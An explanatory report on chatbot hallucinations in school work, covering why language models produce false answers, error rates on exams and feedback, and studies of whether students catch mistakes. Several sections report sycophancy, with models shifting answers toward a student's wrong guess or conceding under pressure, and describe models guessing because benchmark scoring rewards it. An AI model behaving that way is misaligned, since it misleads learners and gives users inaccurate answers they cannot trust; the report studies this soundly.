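# Chatbot hallucinations in school: can students spot the errors, and do the errors harm learning?

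## What is a chatbot hallucination, and how is its effect on students measured?

A chatbot hallucination is a confident, plausible answer that is false or unsupported. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), which produce answers by predicting what text is likely to follow whatever the user has typed. A student who asks a chatbot for help with homework may get a wrong date, a bad method for a maths problem or the title of a book that doesn't exist, all written as fluently and confidently as its correct answers.

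Psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists have tested whether students notice a chatbot's errors and whether those who miss them end up knowing less than they otherwise would. The participants were often university students or other adults, so the results can't be assumed to apply to fourteen-year-olds. The results are also easy to misread without knowing what each team counted as an error and what it counted as noticing one.

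### How an LLM arrives at a wrong answer

Developers build an LLM in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts well which token (a word or a piece of one) comes next. The text isn't labeled as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains. When a student types a question, the finished model calculates how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, with no step that checks whether the sentence is true.

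In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. The model can produce well-formed dates because its training text is full of them, but this particular date appears there rarely or never. False answers read like true ones because grammar, tone and format recur in millions of documents, so the model can reproduce them even when it lacks the fact. In *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) similarly explain to biologists that the same process produces true and invented sentences, and that a made-up citation is no less fluent than a real one.

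Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this into mathematics. They start from an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Take a pile in which half the statements are valid text and half are errors picked at random, and count a statement as "valid" whenever the LLM gives it more than a certain probability. The share that this procedure sorts wrongly is the misclassification rate. Then, roughly,

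error rate of the generated text ≳ 2 × misclassification rate.

The full theorem subtracts two terms, the ratio of valid statements to possible errors and a measure of how far off the model's probabilities are, but both are small in the cases that matter here. A model that cannot sort valid statements from errors therefore cannot reliably write valid ones either. This happens with a birthday that is missing from the training text, because one date is right, 364 are wrong, and the model has no way to tell them apart.

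The bound can be applied to facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and LLMs rarely get them wrong. The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true, so errors on the internet can't be the only reason chatbots make mistakes. In school work, a chatbot is probably more reliable on the water cycle than on the page number of a quotation, though this is an inference that Kalai and colleagues did not test.

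Developers use the second stage, post-training, partly to remove such errors. It reduces them but doesn't eliminate them, and the same researchers attribute the remaining errors to how models are scored. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score, as it can a student's in a multiple-choice exam without negative marking. OpenAI published an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One of its 2025 models, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and gave no answer to 52%. The older o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, with 24% right, but it got 75% wrong and gave no answer to 1%.

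Post-training also makes a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users more than it should. This happens because human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and the model is tuned on their ratings. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists sycophancy as a separate source of hallucination. If a student types "it's hotter in summer because the Earth is closer to the Sun, right?", the chatbot may wrongly agree.

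Experts disagree on whether developers can ever eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no LLM can be free of it on every input, while OpenAI holds that it is avoidable because a model can abstain. These positions are closer than they sound, because the proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know", which misleads nobody. There is also evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true/false questions. These signals don't reliably reach the student, so a chatbot can sound equally confident in its answers even when it has internal signals that some are less certain.

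Many chatbots can now search the web, read files and run code. Sharpton and colleagues think these tools prevent some errors and change the kind that remain. For example, a chatbot can find a real source and still misread it.

### Five kinds of error in school work

The simplest is a false fact: a student asks which planet has the shortest day, and the chatbot answers Mercury. (It is Jupiter.)

A chatbot's solution can use the wrong method even when its arithmetic is correct. Suppose a coat costs £80, and its price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. A solution that treats the two changes as cancelling out gives a final price of £80. The correct price is £76.80, because the 20% cut applies to the raised price of £96.

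An arithmetic slip is a wrong number reached by a sound method. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of undergraduates' real conversations, includes one in school-level maths, where ChatGPT gave the mean of a set of scores as 11 when it was 12.167. In *The potential of large language models for improving probability learning* (2023), lecturers marked ChatGPT-3.5's answers to 85 first-year university probability questions. They found faulty reasoning or a misread type of problem in 15 and calculation errors in 34, and took marks off mainly for the first kind. OpenAI has since replaced that model, so the counts are out of date. The distinction still matters for detection, because a student can use a calculator to catch a slip but not a wrong method.

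The hallucinations most familiar to history and English teachers are invented sources. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title, with a university and year. All three titles and years were wrong. A student who asks a chatbot for a book on child labour in Lancashire mills, with a page number, could also get an invented source.

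The last kind of answer is the insufficient one, which may be true but doesn't solve the task, often because the question left something out. Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Middle School Students' Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT*, gave 63 French students aged 14 and 15 a set of science problems to solve with ChatGPT. In one problem, students had to use a picture to work out which fossils were the oldest. The right answer was the trilobites and the fossils near them, because they lie in the deepest layer. If a student's question left out the picture, ChatGPT could give an answer that wasn't a hallucination but didn't help: the oldest fossils generally lie some metres or tens of metres down, depending on the region's geological history.

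The researchers scored it zero, the same score they gave an answer that put the oldest fossils 50 km down, where the rock is far too hot to preserve any. Their "unsatisfactory" answers therefore include both kinds, so their findings on students' judgement cover more than whether students can spot false statements.

Technical papers don't sort hallucinations consistently. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination "intrinsic" when it contradicts the user's prompt, as when DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word DEEPSEEK, which has one. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies of LLMs in education, uses the same word for an error that stems from the limits of the model's internal knowledge. Sorting hallucinations by what the student sees on the screen avoids this inconsistency.

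### Where students meet these errors

Students who use AI for schoolwork mostly use general-purpose chatbots. Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) surveyed 1,017 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026. Seven in ten used AI tools for schoolwork. Of those, 68% used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and only 14% used a tutoring product such as Khanmigo. A quarter of the users said they hand in AI's answers unchanged. In addition, 43% ask AI to check work they have already finished, so a hallucination can also take the form of a false correction to something the student had right.

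Younger children use chatbots too. In March 2026 the same organisation surveyed 1,204 US children for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of those aged 9 to 12, 58% had used a chatbot, compared with 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. Among children who use any sort of AI, 12% of the youngest group use it for schoolwork every day, compared with 24% of the middle group and 30% of the oldest.

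Such figures depend on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, well below the seven in ten in the spring survey. But Pew ran its survey earlier, in autumn 2025, and asked only about chatbots, while the spring survey also included writing assistants such as Grammarly. Outside the United States, the best figure comes from the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, which found that 46% of 15-year-olds across OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn.

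Children can encounter AI-written answers without opening a chatbot, because search engines now put an AI-written summary above the links. Three quarters of the 9- to 17-year-olds in the March survey had used or come across one. In the spring survey, 12% of teenagers said they first try a search with an AI summary when stuck, slightly more than the 10% who first try an AI tool.

The remaining route is tutoring products. Some restrict the LLM to set material, such as a textbook chapter or a teacher's notes, and others to a sequence of steps the teacher has planned. This leaves less room for invented facts, but the LLM can still misread what it is given or fail in other ways. *EduWild* (2026) tested ten heavily used chatbots that teachers had set up on a platform called Playlab, with US college students acting as the intended users. Two frequent failures, neither involving a false statement,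 were skipping the teacher's planned structure and giving the learner too much at once.

Few children start out wary of AI, and only 35% of those in the March survey correctly rejected the statement that it can tell true from false. Delikoura and colleagues describe the risk as mistaking fluent language for reliable knowledge.

### The measures

Suppose a student reads twenty answers from a chatbot, ten right and ten wrong, and accepts or rejects each. Her detection rate is the share of the wrong answers that she notices, reports or rejects. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. The detection rate alone doesn't measure under-reliance, so a student who rejects all twenty answers has a perfect detection rate even though she has got nothing from the chatbot.

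Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", deals with this. It comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, and its definition is

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. The conversion comes before the subtraction.

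Amira, an invented student, accepts 84% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, so her d′ is 0.99 − 0, or about 1.0. Ben, also invented, accepts 84% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. His d′ is 0.99 − 0.99, or zero, because he accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. Two more invented students show why the detection rate is a poor substitute for d′.

| Student | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Detection rate | d′ |
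|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 84% | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Ben | 84% | 84% | 16% | 0 |
| Chloe | 50% | 16% | 84% | 1.0 |
| Dev | 16% | 16% | 84% | 0 |

Chloe and Dev catch the same share of errors, but Chloe can partly tell correct statements from incorrect ones, while Dev distrusts everything. Amira can tell them apart just as well as Chloe, but is more inclined to say yes.

At 0% or 100%, z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust those scores slightly towards the middle before calculating d′. One student's d′ is very imprecise when it is based on only a few judgements. Abdelghani and colleagues also had their students judge suggested questions for ChatGPT, three good and three bad. If a student accepts two of the bad ones instead of one, the rate of accepting bad questions rises from 33% to 67%. That lowers d′ by 0.86, most of the difference between Amira's and Ben's scores. Group averages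 deserve more weight, but they still depend on the material. Anyone scores higher when the errors are blatant, so a d′ from one study doesn't apply to another with subtler mistakes.

Researchers measure learning by the learning gain, which is the rise in a student's score from a test before the lesson to a test after it, taken without the chatbot. A student who goes from 8 out of 20 to 13 has gained 5 points. Students gain something from most lessons, so a study needs a comparison group that had the same lesson without the errors, or without the chatbot. The test also has to cover what the chatbot got wrong, because otherwise a student can show a good gain and still believe something false that the chatbot said.

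Performance with the chatbot also differs from performance without it. If a student gets 18 out of 20 on homework with the chatbot open, and 11 the next day on similar questions without it, only the second mark measures what she can do alone. Chatbot errors can raise or lower the first mark relative to the second. Copying a wrong answer lowers the homework mark immediately, but only a later test can show whether the student still believes that answer a week later.

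### Noticing, reporting and recovering

Noticing an error, reporting it and recovering the right answer are separate steps, but a detection rate may count any sign that the student didn't accept the error. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, an undergraduate who was given 11 for the mean did all three by replying "isnt it 12.167?" Another student in the same study, working on a problem about two sets that share the number 6, asked whether the overlap didn't affect the answer. That student noticed and reported a fault but left the correction to ChatGPT, which acknowledged the problem in its reply and started again. If a student notices a fault but closes the window without mentioning it, the conversation log won't show that the student noticed.

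Studies that wait for students to speak up will undercount noticing, since some students notice an error but say nothing. Studies that ask students to judge every answer probably overcount noticing, because being asked prompts students to recheck answers in a way that homework does not.

Noticing an error can also take much less knowledge than finding the right answer. If nearly all the scores in a list are above 12, a student can see that a mean of 11 looks odd without adding anything up, but has to calculate the mean to get 12.167. The chatbot's apology doesn't show that the student's correction is right either, since a sycophantic model may concede to a wrong one.

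Abdelghani and colleagues measured these steps separately. Their students rated each answer, could ask a follow-up question when an answer fell short, and then explained the solution in their own words. A student could explain the solution correctly after a poor answer or incorrectly after a good one. Skill at rating answers and readiness to follow up each predicted correct explanations, even after accounting for the share of good answers a student received.

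*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studies people searching for information with a chatbot. It measures recovery another way, by separately scoring users' final answers to the questions the chatbot got wrong. On those questions, people who trusted the chatbot more were right less often, and people with more chatbot literacy were right more often. When the chatbot was correct, higher trust was not linked to fewer right answers. A single accuracy score for all the questions would have obscured this difference.

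## How often do chatbots give students wrong answers?

The strongest models that researchers tested in 2026 got about 2% of ordinary secondary-school science questions wrong, and between 9% and 23% of questions from new Chinese high school exam papers, depending on the subject. Error rates in 2023 were much higher. GPT-4 got about half of the practice problems wrong in a maths trial at a Turkish high school that autumn, and ChatGPT-3.5 made calculation errors in 40% of the university probability questions mentioned earlier.

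The error rate also depends on which model the student uses, whether she includes the diagram and whether she hints at the answer she expects.

### Error rates by subject

The 2% comes from Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*. They tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 2,228 questions matched to a widely used set of US science standards. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B got 98% of both the middle school and the high school questions right on the first attempt. Six other models scored 91% to 98%, and the two smallest, Granite 3.3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 78% to 83%.

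These figures probably make the models look more accurate than they are. An LLM wrote the questions, and a panel of three other LLMs removed any question they disagreed about, so questions that LLMs tend to get wrong could easily have been removed before the test. The top-ranked model, GPT-OSS 120B, was also on the panel.

Real exam papers are a harder test. *LiveK12Bench* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 Chinese high school exam papers published in 2026, so the models are very unlikely to have been trained on the questions. Professional educators wrote the reference answers. The table shows the error rates for five of the twelve models tested.

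| Model | Released | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 12% | 14% | 21% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 13% | 21% | 23% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 17% | 29% | 41% | 28% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 21% | 40% | 55% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 65% | 71% | 71% | 56% |

The scoring is strict because an answer counts as right only if it matches the reference answer, and many chemistry and biology questions have several parts and several pictures. A panel of LLMs marked the answers and agreed with human judgement a little over 90% of the time, so a gap of two or three points between models means little. Marking errors can't explain the much larger gap between GPT-4o and the other four models. GPT-4o is the only one of the five that doesn't work through a problem before answering, and it got nearly four times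 as many maths questions wrong as GPT-5.

By June 2026, leading models scored close to full marks on the gaokao, China's university entrance exam. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News) gave eight of them that year's papers for *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026). Two experienced teachers marked the essays and long answers without knowing which model had written them. Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for first on the science combination, with 708 out of 750. The technology outlet 智东西 (Zhidongxi) reported in *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026) that Tencent's Yuanbao got full marks in maths and 142 out of 150 in Chinese.

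Not every lost mark was for an error, though. Spark X2 lost two of the 17 marks on the last maths problem for using a symbol from university mathematics, and the best essay lost a mark for its length. On the other hand, the newspaper used the best version of each model available on the web, with reasoning set to maximum, and a student on a free account may get a weaker version.

Researchers have tested chatbots less in the humanities. Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026), in *Pass or Fail?*, gave four small and medium-sized open models questions from the Greek university entrance exams of 2020 to 2026. On questions that needed a written answer, Qwen3-32B scored 93% in maths, 89% in chemistry, 75% in physics, 66% in Latin and 63% in history. An LLM marked these answers and could give partial credit, sometimes for a wrong answer that showed effort, so 63% doesn't mean that 37% of the history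 answers were false. Still, a student who has seen Qwen do well in maths would be wrong to expect it to do as well in history.

Within a subject, accuracy can also depend on how hard the question is. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) includes a test of several LLMs on university assignments. The models got nearly all the Python questions right at every level of difficulty, but the earlier models did worse on medium and hard questions in game theory.

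A chatbot can also reach the right answer through a wrong step. Wang and colleagues chose 200 questions that a model could get right by luck, and scored the working separately from the answer. GPT-5 scored 83 out of 100 for its answers and 56 for its working, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 91 and 77. The most common fault in GPT-5's working was misreading the conditions in the question. A student who only checks the final answer against the textbook will miss such a fault, and may use the same faulty method on the next problem.

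### Diagrams, other languages and primary school

Many tests give the model a cropped diagram or a written description of it, as Kyriazi and colleagues did, but a student is more likely to photograph the page. Wang and colleagues imitated this by giving models images of whole pages and the number of the question to solve. The 200 questions had awkward layouts, such as a figure printed far from its question. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% right, Claude Opus 4.6 got 55% and GPT-5 got 50%. Most errors arose when a model connected the wrong picture with the text or overlooked part of it. It is uncertain how much the layouts lowered the scores, because the researchers compared them with the models' maths scores on the full test.

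For the leading models, whether a question includes a figure seems to affect accuracy more than its language does. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compared four models on 433 engineering questions in Persian and in English. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 80% right. Switching languages changed accuracy by no more than five points for three of the four models, but their accuracy fell much more on questions with figures. These were exams for doctoral applicants, so only the comparison between language and figures is useful for schools.

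Small models' accuracy varies more with language than large models' does. On the written-answer questions in the Greek university entrance exams, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31%. KriKri, a model of the same size that Greek researchers made by training Llama 3.1 8B further in Greek, scored 59%. A school that wants to run a small model in a language other than English should therefore test it in that language first.

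There is little evidence on primary-school work. The US science test starts at middle school. Kyriazi and colleagues also used entrance exams for selective Greek state schools, some of them for children about to start middle school, but they didn't report results for the younger children's questions separately. Across both age groups, Qwen3-32B scored 89% on written-answer maths questions but only 52% on closed ones such as multiple choice, perhaps because it solved the problem but didn't give its answer in the required format. Leading models probably make few mistakes on a nine-year-old's arithmetic, given how they do on high school papers, but there isn't enough evidence to give an error rate.

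### Small and free models

*Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues, 2026) compared small and large models on 70 multiple-choice questions from a university course on data visualisation. The researchers chose the subject because it was probably rare in the models' training text. Each question had four options, any number of which could be correct, and the researchers tried twelve versions of the instructions to the models.

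| Model | Options judged correctly | Questions fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 75% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 71% |

The two columns differ so much because a model has to judge all four options correctly to get a question fully right. If it judges each option correctly 91% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right about 69% of the time (0.91⁴). Errors compound the same way in a homework problem with four steps.

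These rates don't apply to school subjects, but the gap between small and large models still matters for schools. A small model is cheap and can run on a school's own computers, which keeps pupils' data there. "7B" means seven billion parameters, the internal numbers that a developer adjusts in training. The DeepSeek model in the table is a small version named after a much larger one, so a teacher who has read about DeepSeek's results could easily expect too much of it.

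A model's size isn't a reliable guide to its accuracy either. In the US science test, Nemotron 3 Nano, with 30 billion parameters, got 97% right, while the older Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, got 93%. The weakest models were also uneven across topics. Llama 3.1 8B, given three attempts at each high school question and graded on its majority answer, scored 96% on human effects on the Earth but only 66% on the Earth's place in the universe. A teacher who tried it on a few climate questions would think it much more accurate than it is.

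### Errors in feedback on students' own work

When students ask a chatbot to check their work, it has to interpret their answer as well as produce the right one. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, measured how often GPT-4 makes mistakes when doing this. In January 2024, 70 students on an introductory statistics course at the University of Munich took an online mock exam with 38 exercises. GPT-4 wrote feedback on their answers, using the lecturers' solutions and marking guidelines. One of the researchers read all 2,389 pieces of feedback, and a second checked those the first had flagged.

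They found errors in 167 pieces, or 7%, which is between two and three per student in one exam. The true figure could be higher, because only one person read most of the feedback, or lower, because the count included anything that might confuse a beginner. Errors were more common in feedback on wrong answers, where students most needed a correct explanation. Based on the published counts, about 11% of that feedback contained an error, compared with under 3% of the feedback on right answers.

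Two mistakes made up 64 of the 167 cases. In one exercise, students had to read quartiles from a new table, and GPT-4 kept using the table from earlier exercises. In another, a variable recorded whether a household had children, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. GPT-4 made no errors on thirteen exercises.

Herklotz and colleagues group the errors by their likely effect on students. Some errors are easy to spot. When ten students correctly answered 0.3021 euros, GPT-4 told them they were wrong and that the answer was 30 cents. In a question about cat and dog owners, it brought in birds and fish. Such errors annoy or distract students, though a hesitant student might still believe them.

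Other errors are convincing. In eight cases, GPT-4 gave a misleading explanation of ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (such as "low", "medium" and "high"), confusing them with nominal variables, whose categories have none. Nothing in the wording would alert a beginner. The researchers worry more about these errors because students may learn the wrong concept without knowing it. However, they used their own judgement to decide which errors were convincing and didn't test which ones students noticed.

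A more recent trial found far fewer errors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested the tutoring model LearnLM with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. Human tutors read every message before the pupil saw it. Among the 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted, they found five factual errors, or 0.1%.

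That rate isn't directly comparable with the 7% in Munich. LearnLM worked on multiple-choice maths questions and was given the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. Many of its messages asked the pupil a question, which made them less likely to contain a false statement. The tutors also looked for errors only in the 926 messages they had edited or rewritten, so the count leaves out any error a tutor had approved. Even so, the trial suggests that a chatbot with a narrow task and good material can have a much lower error rate than a general chatbot has on an exam paper.

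LLMs have also become good at awarding marks. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 answers, each marked by two examiners, from mock GCSEs, the exams that UK pupils take at 16. The best models agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. All three researchers work for Medly AI, so independent confirmation would be welcome. A correct mark doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, and the convincing errors in Munich were in explanations.

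### When the student suggests an answer

A student who asks "Is it C?" may get a different answer from one who asks the same question without a guess. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) measured this form of sycophancy in five OpenAI models, using 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams. The study involved no real students. One version of the questions had no suggestion, while others began with a remark such as "Is it…?" or "I'm thinking it's either… or…", followed by right or wrong options.

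The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, got 68% right without a suggestion. A correct suggestion raised that by up to 15 percentage points, to about 83%, and a wrong one lowered it by up to 15, to about 53%. So a student who starts with the wrong idea could be up to 30 points less likely to get a correct answer than one who starts with the right idea, compared with 8 points for the larger GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 was newer and generally more capable than GPT-4o, but suggestions changed its answers slightly more often.

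In one of Arvin's examples, the right answer was B, and GPT-4.1-nano gave it a probability of 64% when the student suggested nothing. When the student mentioned C, the probability of C rose from 21% to 99%. The effect was weaker where the model had been nearly certain, which may be why it is weaker in more capable models. Arvin asked for a single letter with no reasoning, so his figures may overstate the effect when a chatbot works through the problem first. OpenAI sometimes gave its smaller models to users without a subscription, so students on free accounts may have experienced the larger effect.

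Newer models still do this. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 as tutors under several kinds of pressure. In biology, GPT-5.2 gave way in 14% to 21% of cases under appeals to authority and in 0% to 7% under switches of context. Claude 4.5 gave way in 7% to 17% of cases under appeals to authority and in 12% to 14% under switches of context. Each figure comes from only 42 cases, so small differences don't mean much. The method also differs too much from Arvin's to show whether the problem has shrunk.

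### When the question leaves something out

A capable model can also give an insufficient answer because it lacks material that the student has. Stamatakis and colleagues ran their test with and without the relevant lecture slides. GPT-5.2 got between 50% and 66% of the questions fully right without the slides, and between 81% and 87% of the same questions with them, so the missing slides accounted for a large part of its errors. The slides probably helped because the course used its own definitions and classifications. The same could happen in a school if the teacher has taught three causes of a war and the chatbot gives three others that are also defensible.

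Adding the slides didn't help the small models. Mistral-7B got 29% to 31% right without the slides and only 17% to 26% with them, perhaps because it couldn't pick out the relevant part. Whether more context improves a chatbot's answers therefore depends on the chatbot.

Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, studied a GPT-4 assistant that could look up course materials. In spring 2024, 589 people used it in three undergraduate computer science courses at the Colorado School of Mines. The researchers checked 600 of its responses by hand and judged 92.3% correct and helpful. Another 2.2% contained an error, and 5.5% were unhelpful or not closely relevant. Some students pasted in code without asking anything about it, and none of the sampled conversations showed any deliberate technique for wording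 a question.

### How many wrong answers a student sees in a year

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a student asks a chatbot 200 schoolwork questions a year.

| Error rate | Wrong answers a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | almost 100% |
| 2% | 4 | 98% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 63% |

The last column is calculated as if errors were independent, but the Munich results make that doubtful. If errors cluster in one topic, a student may see none all year or several in a week. Even at the lowest rate, a class of 30 would receive about 30 wrong answers a year.

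Rarer errors could make students check less, since a student who has had fifty good answers in a row has little reason to doubt the next one. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people searching X-ray images of luggage for weapons, who miss a larger share of the weapons when they are rare. Reading a chatbot's explanation is a different task, so a direct test would have to give similar students chatbots with different error rates and count how often they check the answers.

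The evidence from students is indirect. In Munich, 93% of survey respondents rated GPT-4's feedback as useful despite its errors, but the survey doesn't show whether they had noticed the errors. Some students seem to check answers selectively. In Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026), Wang Yuxin, a final-year high school student in Tianjin, said that AI sometimes gives wrong steps on less common physics questions, and that she then turns to textbooks and her teachers' explanations. This is sensible, but it only catches errors she already suspects.

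Students may be better off with the more accurate chatbot even if they check it less. If a student gets 200 answers a year and 2% are wrong, she accepts four wrong answers if she never checks any. If 10% are wrong, she would have to catch more than 80% of the 20 errors to accept fewer than four.

This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful and equally easy to spot, but better models' errors may be harder to spot. Stamatakis and colleagues found that when Mistral-7B answered wrongly, it chose the wrong option most common among students on the course 24% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-5.2. If the pattern holds beyond those 70 questions, a student with a common misconception is more likely to see it repeated in a strong model's mistake than in a weak model's.

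## Can secondary students tell when a chatbot is wrong?

Two small studies suggest that secondary students often can't tell when a chatbot is wrong. In Estonia, 18- and 19-year-olds accepted about half of ChatGPT's wrong answers to maths puzzles and rejected more than a quarter of its right ones. In France, 14- and 15-year-olds accepted ChatGPT's poor answers to science questions almost as often as its good ones. OpenAI has since replaced the models used in both studies. The larger surveys of 2025 and 2026 covered teenagers' beliefs and habits but didn't test whether they could judge a chatbot's answers.

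### Maths puzzles with wrong advice

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. In October 2024, each student worked online through eight puzzles from the Kangaroo maths competition. The puzzles required careful reasoning, but they came from the set for grades 7 and 8, so the maths was within the students' reach.

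Each puzzle appeared above a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer and working. Four answers were right and four were wrong. The students had to say whether they would use ChatGPT's answer. Those who said yes moved on, and those who said no chose from four other options. The researchers had told the students the study was about motivation, so the students had no special reason to look for errors.

On average, the students accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 28.5% of the right ones. All but two accepted at least one wrong answer, and three quarters rejected at least one right answer.

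Puppart and Aru didn't calculate d′, but their published rates are enough to work it out. The students accepted 71.5% of right answers and 52.1% of wrong ones, so the pooled d′ is 0.57 − 0.05, or about 0.5. That is better than guessing, but only half of Amira's score in the earlier example.

Even this modest score depends on which puzzles the researchers chose. Students accepted the right answers to two of the puzzles 86% of the time, but to the other two only 57%, hardly more often than they accepted wrong answers.

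Some of the errors were visible in ChatGPT's working. In a puzzle about a faulty scale, ChatGPT calculated that one object weighed minus 200 grams. Another puzzle gave the ages of four girls as 3, 8, 12 and 14, but ChatGPT's working included an age of 6. More than half of the students accepted each answer. They may have read only the final line, but the researchers didn't record what the students looked at.

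Rejecting a wrong answer didn't usually lead to the right one, as the counts for the four puzzles show.

| Puzzle | Accepted the wrong answer | Rejected it and found the right one | Rejected it and chose another wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugs at a meeting | 17 | 9 | 10 |
| Ages of four girls | 21 | 10 | 5 |
| Two inaccurate clocks | 18 | 1 | 17 |
| Faulty scale | 19 | 2 | 15 |

The students rejected wrong answers 69 times and then found the right answer in 22 of those cases. On the clocks and the scale, they did worse than if they had picked one of the four remaining options at random. Some of these students may have had a good reason to doubt ChatGPT and then failed to solve a hard puzzle. Others may have preferred to try it themselves. The study had no group without ChatGPT, so it's unclear how many students could have solved the puzzles on their own.

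Across all eight puzzles, 43% of the students' final answers were right. A student who accepted everything ChatGPT said would have scored 50%. The gap is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the later options, so students who rejected a right answer could no longer choose it. Still, the students rated their confidence that each answer was correct at about 3.6 out of 5 on average.

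The sample was small and far from random. Puppart and Aru invited 72 schools, but only ten took part and only 42 students finished. They excluded six of those students for rushing. With the remaining 36, the 52% could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 62% among similar students. Volunteers may also be keener on ChatGPT, or better at maths, than their classmates, and these differences would probably push the result in opposite directions.

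Using screenshots also changes the task, because a student in a real conversation can ask ChatGPT to explain a step or try again, which might expose the error. But the Estonian students had to decide formally whether to use each answer, which few students do for homework, and this may have made them more careful than usual. They had little to lose by being careless, though, since the prize lottery was open to everyone who took part. It is unclear whether students would catch more or fewer errors at home.

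### A text about ChatGPT's limits

Before the puzzles, Puppart and Aru gave 19 of the students a text meant to raise their AI literacy. It explained that ChatGPT predicts the next word, and it gave advice on writing prompts and checking facts. Screenshots showed real mistakes, including one in which ChatGPT described the Estonian statesman Jaan Tõnisson as an Olympic wrestler. The text also warned that ChatGPT sounds confident when it is wrong and that its mistakes are hard to predict. The other 17 students read only the introduction, which described what ChatGPT is good for.

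The first group read for an average of 4.3 minutes and the second for 0.9 minutes. The d′ values in the table again come from applying the formula to the published rates.

| What the students read | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 81% | 56% | 0.7 |
| Introduction and limits | 63% | 49% | 0.4 |

The drop in right answers accepted was statistically significant, with under-reliance rising from 19% to 37%, but the drop in wrong answers accepted was not. The text seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them better at telling when it was wrong. The lower d′ might mean that they got worse, but with so few students, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

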